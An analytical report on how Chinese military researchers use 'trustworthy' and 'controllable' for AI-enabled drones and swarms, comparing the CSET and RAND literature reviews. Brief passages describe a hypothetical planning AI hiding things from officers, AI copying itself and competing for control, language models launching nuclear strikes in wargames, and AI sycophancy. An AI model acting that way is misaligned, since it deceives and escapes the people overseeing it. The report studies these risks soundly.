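# Chinese defense research on trustworthy and controllable unmanned systems

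## What "trustworthy" and "controllable" mean in Chinese military research

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are building artificial intelligence into pilotless aircraft, ground robots, uncrewed boats and the software that helps officers plan operations. Engineers at military academies, state arms companies and civilian universities publish research on how to keep these systems dependable and under command. They repeatedly use the words 可信 (*kexin*, "trustworthy") and 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable"). A trustworthy system is, roughly, one whose behavior is reliable, robust, predictable and explainable enough to depend on. A controllable system is one that people can direct, limit and stop.

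Both words have several meanings. An engineer who calls a drone "controllable" may mean that its operator can recall it, that it flies steadily in gusts, or that none of its chips come from abroad. These aims have different motives, so a reader has to work out which one a paper addresses before judging whether it shows that Chinese defense researchers fear losing control of their machines.

### Intelligentization and its machines

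The research is part of a larger program that the PLA calls intelligentization (智能化), which builds AI into weapons, command and logistics. The program is a top priority for Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Its most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a study from the American institute RAND.

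Intelligentization builds on two earlier steps. Mechanization gives the forms modern weapons in sufficient numbers, and informatization connects those weapons and collects data on what they do. Intelligentization adds AI to manage the data and automate some of the weapons. In an artillery brigade, mechanization would mean new guns, informatization would mean a single screen showing every gun's position and ammunition, and intelligentization would mean software that recommends which gun should fire at which target. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, dates the shift in doctrine to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from China's National Defense University that made intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict.

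Above all, the PLA wants speed from AI. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025, and found that many dwell on the "kill chain", the sequence from spotting a target to striking it. The PLA hopes that AI will shorten this sequence, let it run at larger scale and cut its cost. The US-Israeli campaign against Iran has added to the pressure. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, urged faster integration of AI. But a faster kill chain leaves people less time to notice mistakes, which gives engineers a practical reason to care about reliability well before any question of runaway machines comes up.

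The systems range from single vehicles to swarms and decision-support software. The PLA has used single vehicles such as armed robot dogs from the Chinese firm Unitree in drills, according to a Reuters investigation published in the Taipei Times (2025). A swarm is many vehicles that coordinate and take orders as a group. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives, though Reuters could not establish whether they were delivered. Decision-support AI predicts, ranks options or drafts plans for a commander, who makes the choice. The same investigation found that researchers with PLA ties were developing software to quickly analyze satellite and drone images for military planners.

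A borderline case in that last category is a "virtual commander" at the National Defense University. Stephen Chen, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, writes that it holds supreme command in computer war games but is confined to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its forces.

Chen, Sun and Wang (2022), in *From Unmanned Systems to Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, define an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system that carries out its missions with no operator aboard. The definition does not require intelligence or specify who or what steers. The paper describes a progression from machines that can only follow a program, to machines that sense changes around them and adjust, to machines that match or surpass people at many tasks. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, criticize military writers for blurring "remote",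 "automatic" and "autonomous". A person flies a remote drone by joystick, an automatic drone follows fixed waypoints, and an autonomous drone finds its own way around an unexpected radar. Operators need a reliable radio link to control a remote drone, whereas designers control an autonomous one by limiting what it may choose.

Swarms are harder still, because their members can accomplish a joint task through simple cooperation, without a central controller, so there may be no single vehicle whose shutdown stops the rest. Chen and colleagues observe that most research has dealt with individual robots, and they list the control principles and failure mechanisms of large swarms among the open problems. Chinese researchers are already interested in mixed groups. *智能无人集群系统跨域协同技术研究现状与展望*, by Jiang (江), Wen (温) and colleagues (2024), reviews work on swarms whose members operate together across air,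 land and sea.

### The vocabulary and its traps

*Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the closest thing to a shared dictionary. Its working group included two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, so its definitions are close to military thinking, but they are not doctrine.

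The group says "trustworthy AI" systems should become more transparent, stable, explainable, predictable, fair and reliable. People should be able to review and trace them, and they should always stay under human control. The group defines a reliable system as one that meets its goals under varied conditions, resists a certain amount of malicious attack and has a fallback for severe problems. An explainable system gives people understandable reasons for a decision, though it need not prove that the decision was the best available. Controllability, which the group also calls "human control", means that people can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or end what the system does, and that a human carries the final responsibility.

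In this usage, controllability is one part of trustworthiness, and the goal of a paper on either may be as ordinary as a backup autopilot. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) found in 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that defense authors themselves often express doubts about trustworthiness.

The everyday word 安全 (*anquan*) is harder to interpret because it can mean either "safety" or "security". Zhao (赵, 2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, distinguishes the two by the direction of harm in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), a plea to fellow engineers. Safety concerns what a system may do to its surroundings through faults, weak performance or foreseeable misuse, while security concerns what attackers may do to the system. Engineers also argue for them with different evidence, using hazard analyses and failure rates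 for safety, and threat models and access controls for security.

Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have an answer to every hazard they have identified. An attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs one that shifts the car's perception thresholds, so a security failure invalidates the safety claim. If a review panel's papers mention only an "安全 problem", which could mean safety or security, the panel may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the update got in. Zhao would like engineers to write 安保 (*anbao*) for security, but would leave the titles of existing laws and standards unchanged. The essay is about civilian engineering, but the same ambiguity affects writing about drones. A Chinese paper on their "安全 control" may deal with collisions or with hijackers, and the reader has to look at what goes wrong in its scenarios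 to find out which.

The phrase most likely to mislead foreign readers is 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*). It literally means "autonomous and controllable", and Chinese diplomats also use 自主 for autonomous weapons, but in policy documents the phrase usually refers to independence from foreign technology. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi, in an April 2025 speech, called for mastery of high-end chips and basic software and for a 自主可控 system of AI hardware and software. CSET's English version has "autonomously controllable", which could be misread as describing control over an autonomous machine. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* interprets the passage as a call for independence from foreign suppliers, and the surrounding references to chips support that reading. A few paragraphs later, Xi addressed the risks of AI and called for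 monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it safe, reliable and controllable.

The two senses overlap. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explains "controllable" in this phrase and in the related phrase 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") as behaving as expected and without outside interference. A flight computer with a foreign back door would not be controllable in either sense, since it is neither home-grown nor fully under its operator's control. Regulators, however, have emphasized the supply-chain sense. They wrote "secure and controllable" into the 2019 draft of China's cybersecurity review rules and replaced it with "supply chain security" in the final text of 2020. As a rule of thumb, the term refers to self-reliance when the thing being controlled is a chip, an operating system or a supplier, and to human control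 when it is a vehicle's behavior.

### Loss of control

Chinese writers use 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") for the opposite of control. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) came out of a February 2025 meeting with the Brookings Institution in Munich, where the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine. In December, Li Qiang, who directs the military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed loss of control in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. Writers had generally treated it as the absence of control, however control was defined.

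Li distinguishes two dimensions of losing control. In one, the thing itself stops working according to set rules or human intentions. In the other, people lose the ability to handle and manage it. Either can happen without the other. For example, a faulty sensor could send a drone off its route while the operator's link still works and the operator can bring it down. Or a drone could fly exactly the route it was given while jamming blocks the order to return. Li's proposed definition covers both cases by counting an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate toward the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

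The material Li gathered also shows how broadly 失控 is used. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a dramatic version, in which an AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. A 2025 white paper on AI agents defines "behavioral loss of control" as an agent leaving its preset track because of a mismatched objective, a failure in managing resources or gradual drift, with unpredictable physical results. Chinese writers therefore had partial definitions but had not agreed on one. An engineer who keeps a quadcopter on course in a crosswind is preventing 失控 in the broad sense, so the word alone is not evidence that the engineer worries about machines seizing power.

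Li, a lawyer, also borrows a distinction from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organize or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof of direct orders for particular acts. Under this distinction, a swarm commander who sets the area, the mission and the rules would have something like overall control, and one who orders each strike would have effective control. Military writers usually use the image of a loop to make a similar distinction.

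### One mission, told three ways

The loop is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and the question is what role the person has in it. One example is a drone that searches a coastal road for a mobile radar.

With a human in the loop, the drone finds a truck that looks like the radar and sends back pictures while circling. It strikes only if an officer studies the pictures and orders it to. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British guide to military AI ethics, sets a stricter standard that requires human input at every stage.

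With a human on the loop, the drone finds the same truck and signals that it will strike in forty seconds. The strike goes ahead unless the officer watching cancels it.

With the human out of the loop, the officer marks a stretch of road, loads a description of the radar and launches the drone. The drone then searches the area, chooses a target and strikes it, and nobody can call it back after launch.

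When jamming cuts the radio link, what happens next depends on the drone's default. If the officer is in the loop, the drone keeps circling until its fuel runs low, but if the officer is on the loop, the strike goes ahead unless the designers have programmed the drone to hold fire when it receives no signal. Supervision that depends on a radio link can therefore fail when enemy interference is heaviest.

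Governments draw the legal lines in different places. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. The definition includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, so it covers the on-the-loop drone. China told the United Nations in 2022 that it wants to prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. CISS reproduces the five criteria for that class: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes during the whole mission, nobody can terminate it once it starts, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human prediction. If a weapon must meet all five, one with a working abort command is not "unacceptable". "Acceptable" weapons must allow human intervention at any time. The out-of-the-loop drone on the coastal road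 falls into neither class, because nobody can recall it but it attacks only radars and learns nothing new.

Practice may be changing faster than the definitions. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the war in Ukraine has effectively ended the requirement for a person to approve every lethal engagement. It proposes holding commanders responsible instead for the programs they select and the map areas they designate. Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) reports that *PLA Daily* keeps assuring its readers that the human commander retains final authority.

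Decision-support software fits the image less well, since it doesn't carry out strikes itself. A Chinese review, *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, sorts decisions by whether the human, the machine, or both together take the lead. Who leads is arguably the better question to ask about planning software, because a commander who signs every plan it drafts without time to read any of them is only nominally in the loop.

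### Who does the work, and who pays

Authors within the PLA come from institutions including the National University of Defense Technology, the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University. State-owned groups do much of the contract work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* names CETC (electronics), CASC (aerospace) and NORINCO (land weapons) as the leading state-owned winners of AI-related military contracts. Civilian universities are also deeply involved, especially the seven known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense". Acquisition Talk's *Report on China's defense S&T key labs* (2022) cites a count of 32 defense key laboratories at civilian universities, 23 of them at the Seven Sons. Northwestern Polytechnical University has six, Beihang University five, Harbin Institute of Technology four and Beijing Institute of Technology three. The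 Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counts at least 68 universities that officially belong to the defense system or come under the state agency for the defense industry.

This report distinguishes between who funded the research and who employs its authors, because the two support different conclusions. Research is defense-funded if the paper or the call for projects identifies a military or defense-industry funder, which means someone in the defense system wanted that problem solved. Research is defense-linked if it comes from PLA or defense-industry authors or laboratories but its funder is civilian or unstated. Defense-linked research shows what these researchers study, but it is much weaker evidence of what the military ordered.

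The affiliations and funding listed on a paper's first page usually show how it is connected to defense. In *有人/无人机智能协同*, Lü (吕), Ran (冉) and colleagues (2024) review cooperation between crewed aircraft and drones and call it a potential commanding height of future war. Their affiliations include Beihang and a CETC research institute. The review is defense-linked, but its funders are all civilian: the National Natural Science Foundation of China (three projects), a fund for central universities and a Beijing talent program.

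A military subject is weak evidence of military funding. *有人/无人机协同作战*, by Zhang (张), Li (李) and colleagues (2023), is openly about winning air battles with mixed formations, but its project number, 2022JM-412, belongs to a basic-science program of Shaanxi province. *新质航空装备发展推动智能控制应用的几点思考*, by Cui (崔), Jiang (蒋) and Liu (刘) (2024), is defense-linked because they work at a flight-control institute of AVIC, the state aircraft maker, but calling it defense-funded would require a named military funder. The article by Chen, Sun and Wang on autonomous systems has a weaker defense link. All three list a Beijing Institute of Technology laboratory among their affiliations, but the funding came from Shanghai city programs and the national science foundation, so the link rests on the university's place among the Seven Sons.

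A Chinese military laboratory's name may not show that it is military. Defense Science and Technology Key Laboratories date from 1991 and form China's highest-level network of military laboratories, according to *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI). Their names often omit the word "defense", particularly in English. For example, CASI's database lists the Defense S&T Key Laboratory of Advanced Composite Materials with the alias National Key Laboratory of Advanced Composites, which sounds like a civilian facility.

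Researchers on a classified project can hardly name its sponsor in an open journal, so the published record probably makes the civilian share of funding look larger than it is. ASPI notes that universities do enough secret work that a Chinese government agency oversees how they protect it. Outsiders rarely see budgets, trial results or accident reports, and Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not represent what PLA units do. Cui and colleagues found in a simulation that crewed and uncrewed aircraft together outperformed drones alone. If the PLA has made the same comparison with real aircraft and jamming, it has good reason to keep the result secret.

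## What defense authors say can go wrong

Chinese officers and defense engineers write openly about how military AI might fail, but two American reviews of their work seem to reach opposite conclusions. One reports widespread misgivings about AI that nobody can explain, predict or control, while the other reports that PLA authors write very little about AI escaping human control. The reviews disagree mostly because they covered different articles and meant different things by "control".

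### What 59 articles complain about

The misgivings come from *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study of 59 journal articles. Sam Bresnick had kept hearing in Washington that China was overtaking the United States in military AI and cared less about the risks. According to the podcast episode *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), nobody who made these claims could back them up to Bresnick's satisfaction, so Bresnick spent about six months reading what Chinese experts had written themselves.

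Bresnick searched CNKI, a large database of Chinese papers, for titles and abstracts that paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". The search found about 250 papers from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 130 were about military AI. Bresnick read them all, then concentrated on the 59 that discuss barriers to building or fielding it.

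PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 articles, and people at defense companies and institutes wrote 16, so at least 36 have a defense link. Academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight list no affiliation, two come from companies with no clear defense ties, and one from a ministry. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies. Bresnick recorded who employed the authors but not who paid for the work, so we can't tell from the review how many articles were defense-funded.

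Bresnick sorts the authors' doubts about trustworthiness under six headings and gives 20 examples.

| Quality in doubt | Examples | A typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Poor explainability is a risk in nuclear command or early warning |
| Predictability | 4 | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents and mistakes |
| Reliability | 3 | Unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely |
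| Controllability | 2 | People may not be able to control AI fully, which could endanger society |
| Robustness and security | 2 | Inputs designed to cause errors can deceive neural networks |
| Bias | 1 | Image-recognition algorithms are prone to bias |

The table's 20 examples are illustrations and don't show how many authors hold each view. Bresnick's notes trace them to 18 articles, one of which, Zeng Zilin's study of how the US Army is adopting AI, supports five examples. Bresnick calls controllability perhaps the most important concern, since losing control of a system could escalate a conflict, but the table offers little evidence under that heading. Its controllability examples come from two articles on legal questions, one by Du Jin on crimes involving AI weapons and one by Zhang Guyue on the laws of war.

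### From a false alarm to a war

Most of the scholars whom Bresnick cites think that AI and related technologies could upset strategic stability, roughly the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. Several authors worry about false alarms and about people deferring to machines. For example, an algorithm trained on skewed data might report an attack that isn't happening, officers who have come to rely on it might not check, and their government might retaliate.

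Others point out that current AI can calculate but not make value judgments, so it cannot tell fighters from civilians. They fear that autonomous systems will kill civilians or fire on their own side.

Defense authors also worry that untrustworthy AI won't win battles, because soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all. This would be a problem even for an army that cared nothing for civilians, so an author who calls for trustworthy AI may have combat performance in mind as much as safety.

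Much of the review concerns more ordinary problems with data and testing. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data to train software on. Exercises produce some, but they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a system trained on that data may behave differently in battle. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some military data exists only on paper. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy tries to deceive whoever collects it. Several authors also think that China lacks adequate standards and test methods for such systems.

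The authors also describe adversaries contaminating training data, tampering with algorithms, or breaking into a network and taking over the machines it controls. In these scenarios, operators lose control of a weapon to other people. PLA-affiliated authors writing in *Foreign Affairs Review*, a Chinese journal, cite a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to show that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable.

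Communications are another weak point. Jamming can cut a drone off from its ground station, and long-range data links barely work under water. Some authors want better networks, while others want more autonomy so that a vehicle can continue its mission when the link fails, though this leaves the operator with less control over the mission.

Despite these risks, the authors tend to favor going ahead. They repeatedly call AI a "double-edged sword" but also regard it as China's best chance of overtaking the US military. Bresnick mentions at least one author who explicitly urges caution in applying AI.

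### What the sample can't show

Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discuss barriers. They show what some Chinese defense authors think can go wrong, but not whether most Chinese defense authors worry about trustworthy AI.

The 45 percent figure (59 of 130 articles) doesn't measure the share of authors who distrust AI, because an article could qualify by describing problems with sonar or bandwidth, and Bresnick gives no separate count of those that raise concerns about trust. The 130 articles are also not a cross-section of Chinese defense research. Six of the seven keyword pairs in the search involve deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so the search will find articles about escalation but miss an engineer's paper on keeping drones from colliding if the title and abstract never mention weapons.

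One of Bresnick's rules for interpreting the articles probably inflates the number of worries. Criticizing the PLA in print can damage a career, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that its author thinks the PLA is weak there. That is reasonable, but an author who recommends research on better sensors may just want a grant to build them. Censorship lowers the number, because authors may leave out their real doubts and censors may remove whole articles. People who know about the newest systems are also unlikely to discuss them in public. Bresnick doesn't claim that the authors influence policy.

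None of this weakens the review's main point, because a few dozen articles are enough to refute the claim that nobody in the Chinese system cares about AI risks.

### What RAND found, and didn't find

Wang and colleagues at RAND read later material, from January 2024 to July 2025. They started with a few journals and added others as they went, ending with 16. The journals are mostly for engineers, with titles such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. Where a journal did not put full texts online, the team used abstracts or summaries. They also went through the publications of one college at the National University of Defense Technology and searched news media, including *PLA Daily* and state television. They did not record funding either, but list it as something to add in future work.

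Scarce data is a major complaint among PLA researchers too. Underwater sensors are limited, few deep-sea datasets exist, and real examples of complex air combat are hard to get. The researchers propose collecting more real data, generating synthetic data, and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples.

Another concern is how people will use the software. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for anything, so its users have to ask it sensible questions, understand its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. The PLA's list of "five incapables", things its officers often struggle to do, includes judging a situation independently and handling the unexpected, and officers with these weaknesses are poorly placed to assess what an AI model tells them.

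PLA authors write at length about enemy interference, including back doors, malicious code, and attacks on the computing centers and power plants that AI depends on. They expect an opponent to fabricate signals, maps and videos to fool the PLA's software. Wang and colleagues quote a claim that AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" instead of clearing it.

Software can also mislead its users without enemy interference. *PLA Daily* authors describe "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the algorithm selects and overlooks other explanations. Researchers also worry about hallucination, in which a language model generates false information, and about mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them.

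Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation, political instability, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and uncontrolled AI agency, meaning AI that acts on its own beyond human direction. Western specialists routinely discuss all of these. The team says it cannot determine the reason, but offers several guesses. PLA researchers may not be interested, or may not appreciate the risks. They may discuss such sensitive matters only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may regard some of these topics as the business of civilian safety specialists.

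The last guess has some support. The government framework that warns of AI copying itself comes from the civilian side. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic were warning about. A missile engineer might reasonably assume that someone else is handling these dangers.

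Secrecy is harder to test, since outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA has a secret literature on runaway AI or none at all. Lim treats omissions in *PLA Daily* as evidence of what the institution permits itself to say, not of what officers overlook. That seems right for the journals as well.

Wang and colleagues may also have looked in the wrong journals, a possibility they do not list. People submit papers on improving missiles to *Tactical Missile Technology*, but an essay on whether humanity can govern a superior intelligence would probably go somewhere else.

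### Do the two reviews conflict?

Bresnick found that the articles often discussed escalation, while Wang and colleagues found little discussion of it. These findings seem to conflict, but Bresnick searched for articles on nuclear weapons and strategic stability, which would be expected to discuss escalation.

The two reviews also drew on mostly different journals. Bresnick lists the seven journals that supplied the most articles, and none of them is among RAND's 16. Two of RAND's journals appear once each in Bresnick's notes, one for an article on missile seekers and the other for an article on American and Russian nuclear systems. Several of Bresnick's sources on escalation come from international relations journals, such as *Foreign Affairs Review* and *Global Review*, while RAND's list includes none.

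RAND's sample also includes a warning closely related to escalation. Wang and colleagues quote Shi Haiming and co-authors at the National University of Defense Technology, who warned in 2024 that once a "hegemonic country" deploys autonomous weapons widely, its threshold for military action will fall. Shi and co-authors attribute this risk to a foreign power.

Opinion may also have changed between the two periods. ChatGPT appeared a month before Bresnick's cutoff, which probably explains why hallucination appears in RAND's review and not in Bresnick's. Perhaps authors lost interest in strategic stability once they had language models to experiment with, or editors became more cautious. We can't separate these effects from the difference in sampling. Rerunning Bresnick's keyword pairs on articles from 2023 onward could separate them, and in the podcast Bresnick names those years as a subject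 for future research.

The two reviews conflict even less on loss of control, because they are largely about different problems. Most of the doubts that Bresnick collected concern systems that make errors while pursuing the goal their designers gave them, such as a coastal defense system that mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat and fires. Training that system on more pictures of fishing boats would help. RAND's "uncontrolled AI agency" is about systems with aims of their own, such as a planning system that learns that officers who look too closely tend to cancel its operations, and starts hiding things from them. More training data might only make it better at hiding. A defense engineer could work on misidentified boats for a whole career without considering this second problem.

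Bresnick's example that people may be unable to fully control AI, endangering society, is vague enough to include AI that pursues its own ends as well as other failures. But nothing in Bresnick's findings contradicts RAND's claim that PLA authors rarely discuss AI that pursues its own ends.

### Criticism by way of foreigners

This section has so far taken the articles at their word. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, argues that readers of PLA writing have to infer views that it doesn't state openly. Only the Communist Party may make policy, and the PLA treats its specific plans for new technology as secret. A PLA researcher who thinks the army should worry about accountability for autonomous weapons therefore summarizes Western scholars who worry about it, which conveys the concern to Chinese readers without recommending anything.

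Metcalf's best example is a 2021 article on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons by Zhang and Yang, scientists at the National University of Defense Technology. The PLA paid for the research, making it one of the few clearly defense-funded items here, and the article cites only foreign sources. Zhang and Yang discuss collateral damage and the "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine decides to kill. They conclude that the best weapon system at present combines humans and machines, because it keeps the safety and stability of human judgment.

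Bresnick's notes fit the pattern. Zeng's article, the source for a quarter of the examples in the table, is about the US Army. Other sources in the notes have titles about American militarization of AI, the US military's kill chain, and nuclear modernization in America and Russia. If Metcalf is right, some of these sources are also about China.

The argument that Chinese authors reveal their own worries when they summarize foreign ones is hard to disprove, because any review of foreign literature can be counted as evidence for it. Chinese authors also have other reasons to cite foreigners, because a lot of the published work on military AI ethics is Western and American failings make good propaganda. When Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of AI in early 2025, an official PLA social media account warned of "immeasurable risks to the world". The warning could have been sincere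 alarm or a chance to scold the United States, and very possibly it was both.

Chinese authors also criticize some things bluntly. Their complaints about paper records and poor sensors are direct criticisms of the PLA and its suppliers. The need for indirection therefore probably depends on the subject. It should be strongest where a criticism touches on policy, such as how much authority to give a machine, and weakest where it concerns a component. A summary of foreign work is better evidence of a Chinese worry if it ends with advice for China.

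Metcalf also suggests a political motive for wanting control. The PLA is the Party's army, and the Party demands absolute control of it. Even an autonomous weapon that works perfectly is awkward for such an army, because at some point the operator hands the decision to software. None of the AI ethics articles Metcalf read mentions the Party in this connection, so this is an inference from how the PLA writes about military ethics in general.

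The PLA literature includes some discussion of runaway AI. In 2019, Cai and co-authors at the Academy of Military Science published a list of risks from military AI. The list included leaks of personnel data, gaps in military law, and a superintelligence that improves itself and might end up "controlling society or even enslaving humanity".

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a longer treatment by Rong and Hu of the National Defense University, appeared in *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025, well within RAND's period. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to be AI on a par with humans. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

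Rong and Hu see a dilemma over whether to give AGI the authority to fire. If commanders withhold it, the weapons lose much of their power to deter, but if they grant it, human lives depend on a machine with no connection to them. They cite a foreign wargame study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. They also cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They ask whether humans could truly control a powerful AGI, and leave the question open.

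The essay is a good test of Metcalf's argument, because nearly all of its alarming material comes from foreigners. But Rong and Hu also write, in their own voice, that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values. Their closing priorities, learning to work with AGI and guarding against an adversary's surprise attack with it, are more conventional. The essay's English translator saw no follow-up in PLA writing, which moved toward practical matters such as procurement and the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek. That is consistent with RAND's phrase "little attention", though the essay shows there has been some.

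### The picture in 2026

Articles from 2026 are much the same. In March, in the most prominent official statement about losing control, defense ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway". As with earlier warnings, the example was American. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

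The new worries are mostly about software that misleads its users. Liu (2026) reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that a June *PLA Daily* article described models that distort facts to suit a user's biases as a "severe threat".

Enthusiasm is at least as easy to find. Writers in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, described military decision-making as "even evolving toward a 'human-out-of-the-loop' model", according to the EurAsian Times (2026). In August, Major General Zhu, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposed in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should draw up optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Shi Haiming had warned in 2024 about a lower threshold for war. By January 2026, Shi and a colleague were forecasting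 that, in a contest between drone swarms and the weapons built to stop them, finding a target would normally mean destroying it (Pei and Shi, 2026). *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October article on intelligentization in *PLA Daily*, opens with Friedrich Engels's observation that new technology forces armies to fight differently, often against their commanders' will.

Lim found *PLA Daily* writers warning that a model trained on skewed data could direct fire at secondary targets, and writing about fabricated data far more often in 2026 than the year before. New disciplinary rules from the Central Military Commission also condemn "fabricated training results". But in the articles Lim searched, no writer connects the fabrication to Xi's purges of senior officers, which give frightened subordinates a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. Such exaggeration would distort a planning system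 that relies on readiness reports much more than it would affect targeting software trained on sensor images.

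## The rule that a human commander decides

Chinese military writers respond to most of these dangers with the same rule. Software may sort data and draft plans, but a human commander must make the final decision and take responsibility for the result. *PLA Daily* presents this rule to soldiers, and Chinese diplomats and defense officials present a version of it to foreign governments. The rule does not specify which decisions count as final, or what a machine must be able to do for a commander to have real authority over it.

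### How often *PLA Daily* states the rule

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, counted how often the newspaper states the rule. Lim ran a keyword search on the full text of more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, and found roughly 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control. An article counted if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

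| Articles that... | 2018 | 2025 | Growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold | 15% |
| give a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold | 19% |

Statements of the rule grew faster than coverage of AI, rising from 4.7 to 6.1 percent of that coverage. A regular reader would have seen the rule less than once a week in 2018 and about three times a week in 2025.

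The rise is less striking when compared with the number of articles that link AI to command, which Lim says roughly tripled. These articles are a better baseline because others, such as one about a new drone engine, have no reason to mention who gives the orders. If statements of the rule grew 3.4-fold while these articles grew threefold, the share stating the rule rose by only about an eighth, and since the threefold figure is approximate, it may not have risen at all. Writers seem to have repeated the rule at a fairly steady rate as their subject grew. That supports Lim's claim that enthusiasm for AI hasn't crowded out the rule, but it isn't evidence of growing alarm.

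Counting phrases also doesn't show how articles use them. In February 2020, a writer in *PLA Daily* described informatized warfare as war with the "human in the loop" and intelligentized warfare as war with the "data in the loop". The article contains one of Lim's phrases but leans away from human control. Lim also checked for nearby phrases, which may have kept the article out of the count, but nobody sorted the articles by hand. A report on American policy about human control could also have been counted. Officers who write for publication tend to repeat approved formulas, so a phrase may be common mainly because editors like it.

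Because nothing appears in the newspaper without permission, Lim concludes only that the articles show a position the institution has kept authorizing, whatever individual officers believe. The articles don't show how the PLA sets up its weapons.

### Why a person has to decide

The main reason writers give for this rule is responsibility. Lim cites a 2025 article whose author argues that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How Command Skills Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms"), a *PLA Daily* article from December 2026, also assigns ultimate responsibility to people, along with understanding complicated situations and making value judgments. It describes algorithms as better at fast calculation, pattern recognition and handling large amounts of information.

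The argument is roughly that an army must be able to hold someone to account for a lost battle or a massacre. It can't court-martial a program, so a person will have to answer for what happens, and whoever has to answer should decide.

The last step of the argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks, because officers already answer for many things they didn't personally choose, such as their subordinates' actions or deaths caused by a minefield months after they ordered it laid. A commander who chose a drone's software and search area, but none of its targets, could answer for it in the same way. The Lieber Institute's proposal for Ukraine-style warfare takes this approach. The argument therefore rules out a war for which nobody answers, but it still allows machines to make many of the decisions. The commander could also be blamed for choices that a machine made in practice.

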